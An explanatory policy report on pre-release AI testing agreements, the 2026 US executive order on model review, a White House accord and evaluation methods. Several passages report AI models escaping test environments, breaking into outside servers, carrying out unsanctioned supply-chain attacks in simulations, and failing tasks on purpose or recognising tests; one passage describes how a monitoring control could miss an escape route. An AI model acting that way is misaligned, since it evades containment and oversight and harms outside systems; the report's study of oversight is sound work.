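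The agreement also has to cover models that a company uses only internally. El-Mallawany recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An agreement that takes effect only when a release approaches does not cover a model at that stage. The center's agreements permit tests of unreleased models but leave the developer to choose whether those tests happen.

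The agreement also needs a clause on updates. A company may give a released model new tools or let it reason for longer, and either change can make the model more capable even if its name stays the same. All the American agreements include access after release, which the institute can use to test updated models.

### When access begins

If a developer gives an institute access four weeks before launch, the testers might spend the first week connecting their tools and the next two running tests and checking odd results. That leaves one week for the testers to write up a finding and for the developer to read it, reproduce it and fix the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent assessment of AI companies, reports that outside evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. It treats the center and UK AISI as examples of deeper access than most evaluators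 get.

A test of an early version may understate what the final model can do, because developers keep training it until shortly before release. The early version may also not have its safeguards yet. An agreement can address both problems by giving the institute access to an early version for measuring capabilities and a nearly final one for attacking the safeguards.

Under the president's June 2026 order, developers give the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before trusted partners receive it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. A number of days is easy to verify, but this one is only a maximum. A better clause would guarantee the minimum time testers need with the version the company intends to ship, and restart the clock if the company changes it substantially. NIST has not disclosed any such minimum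 in the center's own agreements.

### Versions with reduced safeguards

A tester who asks a finished product how to grow a dangerous pathogen will usually get a refusal. The refusal is evidence about the safeguards, at least for that wording, but not about what information the model contains or what someone could extract by getting around the safeguards. To measure that, testers need a version with the safeguards weakened or switched off.

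Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models without safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement that NIST later removed from its website. "Frequently" suggests that developers decide case by case. An institute should ask for versions with and without safeguards, so that it can measure the danger of the unprotected model and then test how much of that danger the public would face with the safeguards in place.

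The agreement should also include a waiver of the developer's terms of service. AI companies forbid customers to "jailbreak" their models, meaning to write inputs that get around the models' safeguards. Government testers do this as part of their job, and without a waiver the company could close their accounts for breach of contract.

Testers can also ask for white-box access, which lets them examine a model's trained parameters and internal activity as well as its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside evaluators rarely or never see a model's internals, its training data or its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering. The chain of thought is probably the first of these to negotiate for, because a tester who can read it is more likely to notice that a model failed a task on purpose or recognised the test, and the developer does not have to hand over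 any parameters.

Developers have reason to be careful, since a thief would most want the version of a frontier model that has no safeguards. The agreement should settle whether the model runs on the developer's computers or the institute's, who may log in, and who must tell whom when something goes wrong. In autumn 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's own cyber tests, and a separate account of security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

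### Classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce

Some tests are secret. For example, testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon requires someone who knows how the weapons work to write the questions and judge the answers, and both may be classified. The May 2026 agreements therefore support testing in classified environments, although the center's written mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations.

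The experts come mostly from other agencies, through a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were these:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
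- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies. They jointly develop tests, red-team AI models and write risk assessments on subjects from radiological security to conventional military capabilities. A developer therefore doesn't have to negotiate with each agency separately. A small center can also borrow a specialist it couldn't afford to employ, such as a weapons physicist, for two weeks.

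Classified testing makes feedback harder. If the testers find that a model gives real help with a secret step, they may not be allowed to tell the engineers who could remove that ability. The agreement should require that some of the developer's staff hold security clearances and that the testers write an unclassified summary the rest can act on. An institute can also write harmless substitute tasks that call for similar skills. The developer can see everything in these tests, but the results are only useful to the extent that the substitutes resemble the classified tasks.

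### Confidentiality and intellectual property

The developer wants to keep its parameters, methods and launch date secret, and the institute wants to keep its test questions secret, because a model that has seen them in training will score well without having the ability they measure. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes CAISI's work on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. Such software could in principle let an institute test a model without either side handing its material to the other.

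Keeping tests secret has drawbacks. Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany describes as the center's founding director, argued in August 2026 that the government should offer public, standardised testing tools, and that trusted and independent standards matter more than the risk of disclosure. An institute can compromise by publishing its methods but withholding the specific questions.

Ownership is most awkward when a discovery applies to several companies. Testers might find a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards and suspect that it also works on rivals' models. The first developer might regard the trick as confidential, while the institute would want to warn everyone. The American MOUs allow the center to use results for "development of evaluation methodologies", in NIST's phrase, so it can presumably build the trick into later tests. It is unknown whether the center may tell a rival,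 and an agreement should settle that before anyone finds such a trick.

### Who sees the results

TRAINS aims in part to pass findings to national-security agencies for use in their own missions, and a developer may reasonably ask what those missions are. The National Security Agency defends American networks and also spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from an unrepaired flaw in a widely used model. The Defense Department buys from several of the companies whose models the task force tests, so a company could lose a sale over a bad result.

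Britain addressed the second worry in its memorandum with Google DeepMind, under which taking part neither helps nor harms the company when it competes for government work. NIST has not announced an American equivalent.

An agreement that lets "the government" see results also exposes a developer to changes inside the government. In November 2026 ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that agreed to share a weakness with scientists at NIST may not have expected political staff to read about it. Naming the offices that may receive results and requiring notice before adding another would protect both the company and the testers.

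### Feedback and publication

In 2024 the institute announced that it planned to advise Anthropic and OpenAI on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The May 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and to regular feedback through TRAINS. Neither announcement requires developers to reply. An agreement could require a written response to each serious finding without requiring a fix. Responding would take the developer an hour or two and leave a record of what it decided.

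The developer's and the institute's interests diverge most over publication. A developer would like a veto, but an institute that accepts one will publish mostly good news, and readers will learn to discount it. If the institute can publish whatever it likes, it may reveal a trade secret or a working attack, and developers will show it less. In joint research, the usual compromise gives the company a fixed period to remove confidential details but no say over the conclusions.

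The center's publication terms are not public, and ABC News reports that it has stopped releasing its research. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people then install.) OpenAI either agreed to such publication or could not prevent it, and it kept a relationship with the institute despite the embarrassment.

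### Exit and renegotiation

The British memorandum with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months. A term of that length carries an agreement past a change of minister and gives both sides a date to reconsider it. Either party can leave a non-binding agreement at any time, so the exit clause mainly has to make leaving orderly. It should specify who deletes what, whether the testers finish work in progress, and whether the developer still receives findings about a model that is already on sale. Confidentiality should outlast the agreement.

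A government can also stay in an agreement and change its terms, as the United States did. In May 2026 NIST announced that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. According to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs". Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare* noted that the authorities did not disclose what they had changed.

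The two announcements suggest that the agreements' stated purpose changed with the center's mandate, from "safety risks" to national security and "the state of international AI competition". The later announcement dropped the promise of joint feedback with Britain, although the center's March slide still listed an MOU with UK AISI. Press releases follow political fashion more closely than contracts do, so the agreements themselves may have changed less. A developer is safest assuming that an agreement's purpose will change with the government. It can ask for a clause that limits the use of earlier test results to the purposes agreed when it handed over the model.

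### What Britain and Japan have agreed

More is known about the legal form of British agreements than of American ones, but less is known about what the British testers receive. Google DeepMind promised UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, but the published memorandum has no number of days, no list of models and nothing about safeguards. It also covers much else, including Gemini for government departments and a version of Gemini built around England's national curriculum. The UK government's published memorandum with OpenAI is vaguer still. Under it, the two sides "may" expand their existing partnership and develop a programme for sharing technical information.

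These documents supplement testing arrangements that already existed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a further research MOU, with shared data and joint publications, as building on two years of collaboration that included model testing. So the public part of the British system is mostly a statement of political support, and the working terms are probably set out elsewhere.

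Microsoft signed agreements with the United States and Britain at the same time, which allows a closer comparison. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the American work covers adversarial testing methods, with shared datasets and procedures. The British work covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. That last subject would fit poorly within the American center's mandate since 2025.

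A new institute without secure computers or specialist testers might do well to start with a much more limited agreement, such as the memorandum of cooperation that Japan's AI Safety Institute signed with Anthropic in October 2025. The memorandum covers the exchange of information and good practice on evaluation, according to the institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025).

### Why developers sign

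The most practical reason for a developer to work with an institute is that governments know things companies do not. Microsoft, which runs many tests of its own, wrote that national-security testing depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. A company can hire good virologists and hackers, but it cannot easily hire someone with current knowledge of classified weapons work and let that person discuss it with the engineers.

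Microsoft also hopes that testing will build public trust, and a customer will give more weight to an outside test than to a company's praise of its own product. This gives the developer a reason to want a competent institute, though not necessarily one that discloses much publicly.

Companies may also hope to avoid stricter rules. When OpenAI signed in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", as SC Magazine reported. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill with penalties for developers, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* read the remark as a dig at the bill. Altman did not state this motive, and a company could sincerely prefer one national tester to fifty state ones.

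Government pressure also matters. In June 2026, Herald Business, citing the New York Times, described Meta as the only major American developer outside the testing arrangements and reported that officials were pressing it to sign. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported hopes of a quick signature, but no public report of one seems to have followed. Meta's case shows that a large company can decline, at least for a while.

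A testing agreement does not protect a developer from other government action. Anthropic had one when the Commerce Department, the center's parent agency, used export controls that same month to make the company suspend access to two models.

### Agreements without a duty to wait or to fix

No known term of the American agreements requires a developer to delay a launch or fix a fault, so it is reasonable to ask what purpose the agreements serve.

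A developer that learns of a flaw through testing before launch can often fix it cheaply, and engineers who already wanted more time can show their managers a government finding. The company can also no longer claim ignorance. If it ships the model without fixing the flaw and someone uses it to cause harm, a court or a congressional committee may ask for the report. The company will want the testers' help with its next model too, so ignoring them every time would be unwise.

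Some evidence suggests that this works. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of security improvements they made after tests by the center and UK AISI, according to NIST (2025). But a company has its own reasons to close a security hole, so these cases are poor evidence of how it would respond if acting on a finding meant a three-month delay and the loss of its lead over rivals.

A duty to wait could also backfire in a voluntary agreement. A company that knew a bad result would stop its launch might offer fewer models, offer them later, or refuse to sign. An institute without legal powers is probably right to ask for early access and honest answers first.

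### The developer's control over access

The company being tested chooses the model, the version, the starting date and the depth of access, and it can offer less generous terms for the next round if it dislikes the last one. *Frontier AI Auditing* states that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion. Testers who know this may soften their reports without anyone asking them to.

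Testers need the developer's help under any system, since only the developer can supply a version without safeguards and explain how to get the best performance from it. A statute could compel a company to hand over a model, but it would have trouble making the company cooperate fully. Testers can also check a released model through public access, so a company that had shown them a version that seemed less dangerous would risk being caught.

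This reply is good enough for models that a developer chooses to submit, but not for a model the institute has never heard of or a refusal that only the institute and the developer know about. A voluntary agreement can narrow that gap if it lets the institute publish what access it requested, what it received and when. Readers could then judge a clean result from three days with a heavily guarded model differently from one from a month with an unguarded model. Closing the gap completely would require a legal duty for developers to disclose and submit their models.

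### Questions for judging an agreement

- Must the developer tell the institute about every new frontier model, including those it uses only internally?
- How many working days do the testers get with the version that will ship, and what happens if it changes?
- Will they receive a version without safeguards as well as the protected one?
- Which offices may see the results, and may any of them use the results for buying or for intelligence work?
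- Can someone at the developer read the classified findings and act on them?
- Does the developer have to answer a serious finding in writing?
- Can the institute publish a conclusion that the developer dislikes, and report the access it was refused?
- What happens to the model, the data and the unfinished tests if either side leaves or the government changes its priorities?

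## The 2026 executive order on pre-release review and the September accord

Under the center's own testing agreements, each developer and the center agree on what the developer will show and when. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government another way to see unreleased models. Other agencies run this process, and it applies only to models with strong hacking abilities. Unlike the center's agreements, it also includes a stage in which chosen organisations receive the model before its public release so that they can strengthen their defences. Fortune (2026) traced the order to the debut of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

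### The text of section 3

Only section 3 of the order covers pre-release review. It required the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up the system within 60 days. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST.

The officials had to produce two things. One was a classified benchmarking process, which measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which it becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting several of the other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning which test put it over the threshold.

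The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite it as the legal basis for a licence, but Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies can still use powers they already have. Later that month, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center pointed out that this happened before the order's testing process could have begun.

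Section 3 does not cover what happens if the tests go badly. It does not require developers to delay a launch or allow the government to block one. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose model officials kept for 45 days could not sue under the order and would need a separate contract.

NIST's part is small, and some accounts exaggerate it. Tom's Hardware, for example, listed NIST with the NSA and CISA as the builders of the classified benchmark, but the order only requires the builders to consult NIST's director. The arrangement puzzled some in the industry. A source told Axios in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that CISA and NIST usually lead the testing of critical security flaws, and that Treasury's expertise was unclear. The choice of the NSA is easier to defend, since it employs specialists in breaking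 into computer systems, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, praised it. As a result of the order, an agency other than the center decides which models deserve the closest attention, using a test that the center may not be able to discuss in public.

### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the government's access of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* and Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* both wrongly gave the model's public release as the end point of the 30 days.

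The government would therefore usually get the model first, then the partners, then everyone else. The law firm Skadden reads the order this way in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), as does the Congressional Research Service in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. A company that plans its launch from the press accounts could get the date wrong by several weeks.

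The partner stage is the main security benefit of the system. A bank that gets a powerful model three weeks early can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals can use the model to look for them. Another part of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might receive covered models. These organisations have valuable systems but few security engineers, so they will probably need people to help them as well as a model.

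### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives, but he called it off a few hours before it was due to start. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* described a leaked draft under which developers would voluntarily give the government access up to 90 days before wider release.

National-security officials had wanted the 90 days, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system, and that he and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were unhappy about the cancellation. Technology companies had lobbied for a 14-day period. Semafor reported that OpenAI nevertheless supported the order.

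David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser but kept his influence, called the president to object. He argued that the review would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, and he feared that a voluntary process would one day become mandatory, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Several outlets reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also called to oppose it. Musk denied this, and Meta said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the decision. Trump gave reporters a reason close to Sacks's, saying that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

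The administration revived the order within two weeks. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off an order forever, because their models would only grow more powerful. Officials worked through a weekend, and Wiles, Bessent and Sacks met that Monday. Trump signed the order in private the next day.

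The best-documented change was the number of days. Tech Times, relying on a source quoted by Axios, also credits Sacks with the voluntary design and the sentence ruling out licences. But Lawfare quotes the same sentence from the abandoned draft, so Sacks may have secured it in an earlier round, or his allies may have given him too much credit. The end point of the review period may also have changed. Reporters described the draft's 90 days as ending at wider or public release, whereas the signed order's period ends at release to partners. If they described the draft correctly, the cut was smaller than 60 days in practice, because the time between release to partners and wider release is now added to the review period. But some reporters got the signed order's end point wrong, so they may have got the draft's wrong too.

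CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases. He added that everyone in his discussions had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not every new version. The order contains no such limit, and the NSA director applies a secret threshold.

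### Whether testing slows developers or helps them

One argument against pre-release review is the delay. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so a company that holds one back for three months may lose much of the period in which it is worth the most. It also has to keep expensive staff and computers waiting and cannot promise customers a date, while Chinese competitors release their models without waiting. Sacks's fear that voluntary review will become mandatory is also reasonable, because buyers and legislators have often turned NIST's optional guidance into something close to a requirement.

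Supporters of testing reply that an attack would hurt the industry much more than a delay. If criminals used a new American model to empty bank accounts, the victims would include the industry's own customers, and Congress might respond with rules far stricter than a 30-day review. A routine review is also easier to plan for than a sudden intervention. Anthropic could have scheduled a month of testing but could not have planned for an unexpected export-control order. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a commercial version of the argument at the White House in September, saying that "safety is how trust is earned."

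A voluntary review delays the companies that take part, while a rival that declines can release its model at once. This may help explain why OpenAI, on the day Trump signed the order, called for a binding national framework with mandatory pre-release testing by the center. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed this to both sincere concern and self-interest, because mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

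The comparison with China is weaker than it first appears. A review delays a model's release, but the developer can keep training the next one, so a month of testing does not put American research a month behind. The company does lose a month of sales and users. That loss matters, but the review applies only to models above the threshold, and according to Sacks there should be few of those. The objection had force against a 90-day review but is hard to sustain against a 30-day one, especially since the most prominent opponent of the draft said that companies could comply without delay, though that is true only if testing starts early enough.

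### A sample calendar

Suppose a developer has a nearly final model on 1 March. The developer needs until 12 April to run six weeks of its own safety tests. It then plans to give the model to trusted partners for three weeks before launching it publicly on 3 May. The three weeks are an assumption, since the order does not specify a length for this period.

| What the developer does | Government access | Partners receive the model | Public launch | Delay |
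|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no government review | None | 12 April | 3 May | None |
| Runs the review alongside its own tests | 13 March to 12 April | 12 April | 3 May | None |
| Hands the model over after its own tests | 12 April to 12 May | 12 May | 2 June | 30 days |
| Retrains the model, and a new 30 days start on 2 April | 2 April to 2 May | 2 May | 23 May | 20 days |
| Had planned to skip partners and launch on 12 April | 13 March to 12 April | 12 April | 3 May | 21 days |

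The review adds no delay if it happens during work that the developer would do anyway, but it adds the full month if the developer waits until everything else is finished. In the last row, the whole three-week delay comes from the partner stage and none from the government's testers, so a company that objects to "the 30 days" may be objecting to the partner stage.

The 90-day period in the May draft would not have fitted the developer's schedule. Counted from 1 March, it would have ended on 30 May. The public launch would have slipped by 48 days if the period had to end before the partners received the model, or by 27 days if it could run until the launch. The developer could have avoided this delay only by handing over a much earlier version, from which the testers would have learned less about the product.

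The same problem exists on a smaller scale under the signed order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes the tests more accurate, but it pushes developers towards the third row of the table. A sensible compromise is for companies to submit a nearly final version while their own testers are still working.

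### The framework finished in August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline for the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the document with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini also lists "a variety of smaller companies" among those present, but a source quoted in Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Both accounts may be right, because there was more than one meeting that day.

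Outsiders know about the contents from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Their accounts, mostly given to Axios, describe a covered model as a closed-source one (its developer keeps the parameters private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would conduct the review, and the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

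Employees' access to the model would also be limited during the review, but it is unclear whether the drafters meant government staff or the developer's own. For government staff, the limit would be an ordinary precaution against leaks. Nolan took it to mean the developer's staff, which would require a company to stop using its best model internally for up to a month and could hurt it more than a late launch. Such a limit would also address a gap in the center's agreements, which do not require a company to submit a model that it uses only internally.

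The exclusion of open-weight models is the most surprising part, because the order defines covered models by what they can do, not by whether they are open or closed. A dangerous open model is also harder to deal with than a closed one, since nobody can recall it after people have downloaded it, which is a reason to test it before release. According to Axios, officials instead included a statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, attended the meetings, and Huang had seen Trump the week before, though no source has shown that he asked for the exclusion. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they might add open models later.

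Some developers of open models benefit from the exclusion because they have one less procedure to follow. Others told Nolan that it could hurt them, since customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. They also did not know whether they could choose to submit a model. The exclusion matters less for Chinese open models, which worry Washington most, because Alibaba and DeepSeek were unlikely to submit them to the NSA voluntarily.

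Smaller developers have a related complaint about the secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the large companies have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. A start-up that has never seen the document cannot easily ask for the right kind of testing or reassure its investors about launch dates. Even some of those briefed felt they had received little guidance. The government could fix most of this by sending the text to any developer that asks.

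### The government's case for secrecy

The White House had decided by 4 August not to publish the framework. Mitchell's sources said this was for national security and because the document would keep changing with the technology. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. If developers or foreign governments knew the exact tests, they could train a model to stay just under the threshold. The questions might also describe useful attacks. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to learn which companies hold an unreleased model.

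These arguments for secrecy don't obviously apply to the procedure. "There may be good reasons to classify the benchmark," Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell, but he saw no good reason to hide how the program works. Publishing the length of the review, how to appeal a designation and the rules for handling a model would not help anyone write malware. The argument that the document is still evolving is even weaker, since NIST routinely publishes drafts and revises them.

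Critics also worry about what officials could do in secret. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that the public cannot judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who is shaping the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology approved of the order's voluntary design but warned that it must not become a way to punish companies for political reasons. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

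### The freedom-of-information case

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, filed records requests on 7 August and had received no answer by the end of the month. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access to them. The claim about customers is accurate, because officials help choose the trusted partners, but the claim about releases goes further than the text of the order, which leaves that decision to the developer.

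The group narrowed its request in mid-September to four kinds of record. It wanted the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the system, and the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four defendants. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

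- a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record on legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The index lists nothing on the terms of GOLD EAGLE.

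Officials began clearing partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the system was operating before its rules were complete. The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. Developers therefore seem to propose partners from among their existing customers. A large bank that already buys from Anthropic or OpenAI is well placed to be chosen. Rural hospitals, which the White House gave as an example of who should benefit, may never appear on a list if they buy from neither company.

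The government's legal grounds are also hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. In its letter, the government withholds the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified information, and warns of "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework later, or some passages may have been classified from the start. The government also cites a cybersecurity statute and Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and privileged advice. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued in August that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". A court is likely to ask whether the 31 July document is a finished policy or part of a discussion, and whether the government could release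 at least a few paragraphs. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

### The accord of 29 September

While the framework stayed secret, Anthropic reported four incidents in which models under test had broken into outside systems, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text fills one page, with a second for the signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

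Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
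2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They acknowledged that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

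Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". Amodei's description is better. The accord's four layers resemble how banks organise their risk controls, and a company that took them seriously would notice more problems and find them harder to ignore. The accord also covers models during training, which the June order mostly does not, and the quoted text makes no exception for open models.

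### What the accord leaves unmonitored

No government office checks whether the companies keep their promises. The companies do not have to send their audits to the center, publish them or meet a deadline. A company that never appointed an auditor would not break any law, and the public might not find out.

Each company also chooses its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so a reader could not compare two audits that found no problems, even if both companies published them. The companies might agree on a shared method at their regular meetings, but they would then be deciding how they themselves are audited.

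The auditor also has a narrow task, which is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer installs an alarm that sounds whenever a model under test contacts an unapproved internet address. If the auditor tests the alarm 50 times and it sounds every time, the control passes, even if the model can reach the outside world through an approved address. An evaluator from a national institute would more likely start with the model and try to get it out of the test environment.

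Open models create a different gap, because a company can monitor a model that runs on its own computers but cannot see what people do with parameters they have downloaded. "Monitoring during deployment" therefore means little for an open model, and the August framework does not require anyone to test one before release. Companies that did not sign the accord, including Microsoft and every Chinese developer, have made no promises under it.

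The board committee may be the most useful layer because directors, unlike auditors, can order a delay. Its value depends on how independent the directors are. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors. An institute negotiating with any of the six companies could ask for a modest addition to its testing agreement, requiring the company to share a copy of each outside audit and name a member of the board committee to receive the institute's serious findings directly.

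## Testing a model and reporting the result

An institute's evaluators make many choices between first becoming concerned about a model and publishing their test results. A bad choice can leave them with a precise measurement of the wrong thing.

### From a worry to a set of tasks

Evaluators first choose a specific risk, such as a model breaking into a company's network without human help, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too broad to test. A common error is to choose a subject because tests for it already exist. A report may then warn about cyberattacks even though most of its scores come from school mathematics. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for avoiding this error, released by NIST in August 2026, in which organisations build an evaluation in four stages from their own objectives.

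The evaluators then decide what result would matter, before they have any results. For the network attack, it might be one complete takeover in ten attempts, because a real attacker can keep trying. Evaluators who skip this step will find a meaning in whatever number they get, and would write much the same conclusion for 30% as for 60%. They may also be tempted to keep only the benchmarks that suit their argument. CAISI (2026) guarded against that by committing to a set of benchmarks before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

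Evaluators next get access to the model through a testing agreement or, if it is open-weight, by downloading it. The usual mistake is to test one version and draw conclusions about another. Readers have reason to suspect this when a report omits the version, the settings or the state of the safeguards. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators ran the model on their own servers in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to serve to customers. They then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup.

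A good test task resembles the risk being measured and is new to the model. If a task is public, its answer may have been in the model's training data. A sign of this is that the model does well on public tests and poorly on unpublished ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, close behind the 79% solved by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Training on the answers could explain why the gap was wider on PortBench, but so could developers tuning their models for the kind of work in popular benchmarks.

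Tasks can also be too easy. All four models in that evaluation scored between 90% and 100% on a mock mathematics olympiad, so the exam revealed little about which was best.

### Full ability and fair comparison

Evaluators next try to bring out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation, by giving it tools, suitable instructions and enough computing time. If they stop too early, they mistake a limit of the test for a limit of the model. A score that is still rising when the test reaches its computing limit is a sign of this mistake. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that raising the limit changes the measured capability of agents and how fast the frontier appears to move. The prompt can also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower.

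Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so evaluators run each task several times. Reporting only a single run, or the best of many, is an error, and a percentage without the number of attempts is a sign of it. More runs cost more, so UK AISI released a tool called optstop that keeps running tasks where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise.

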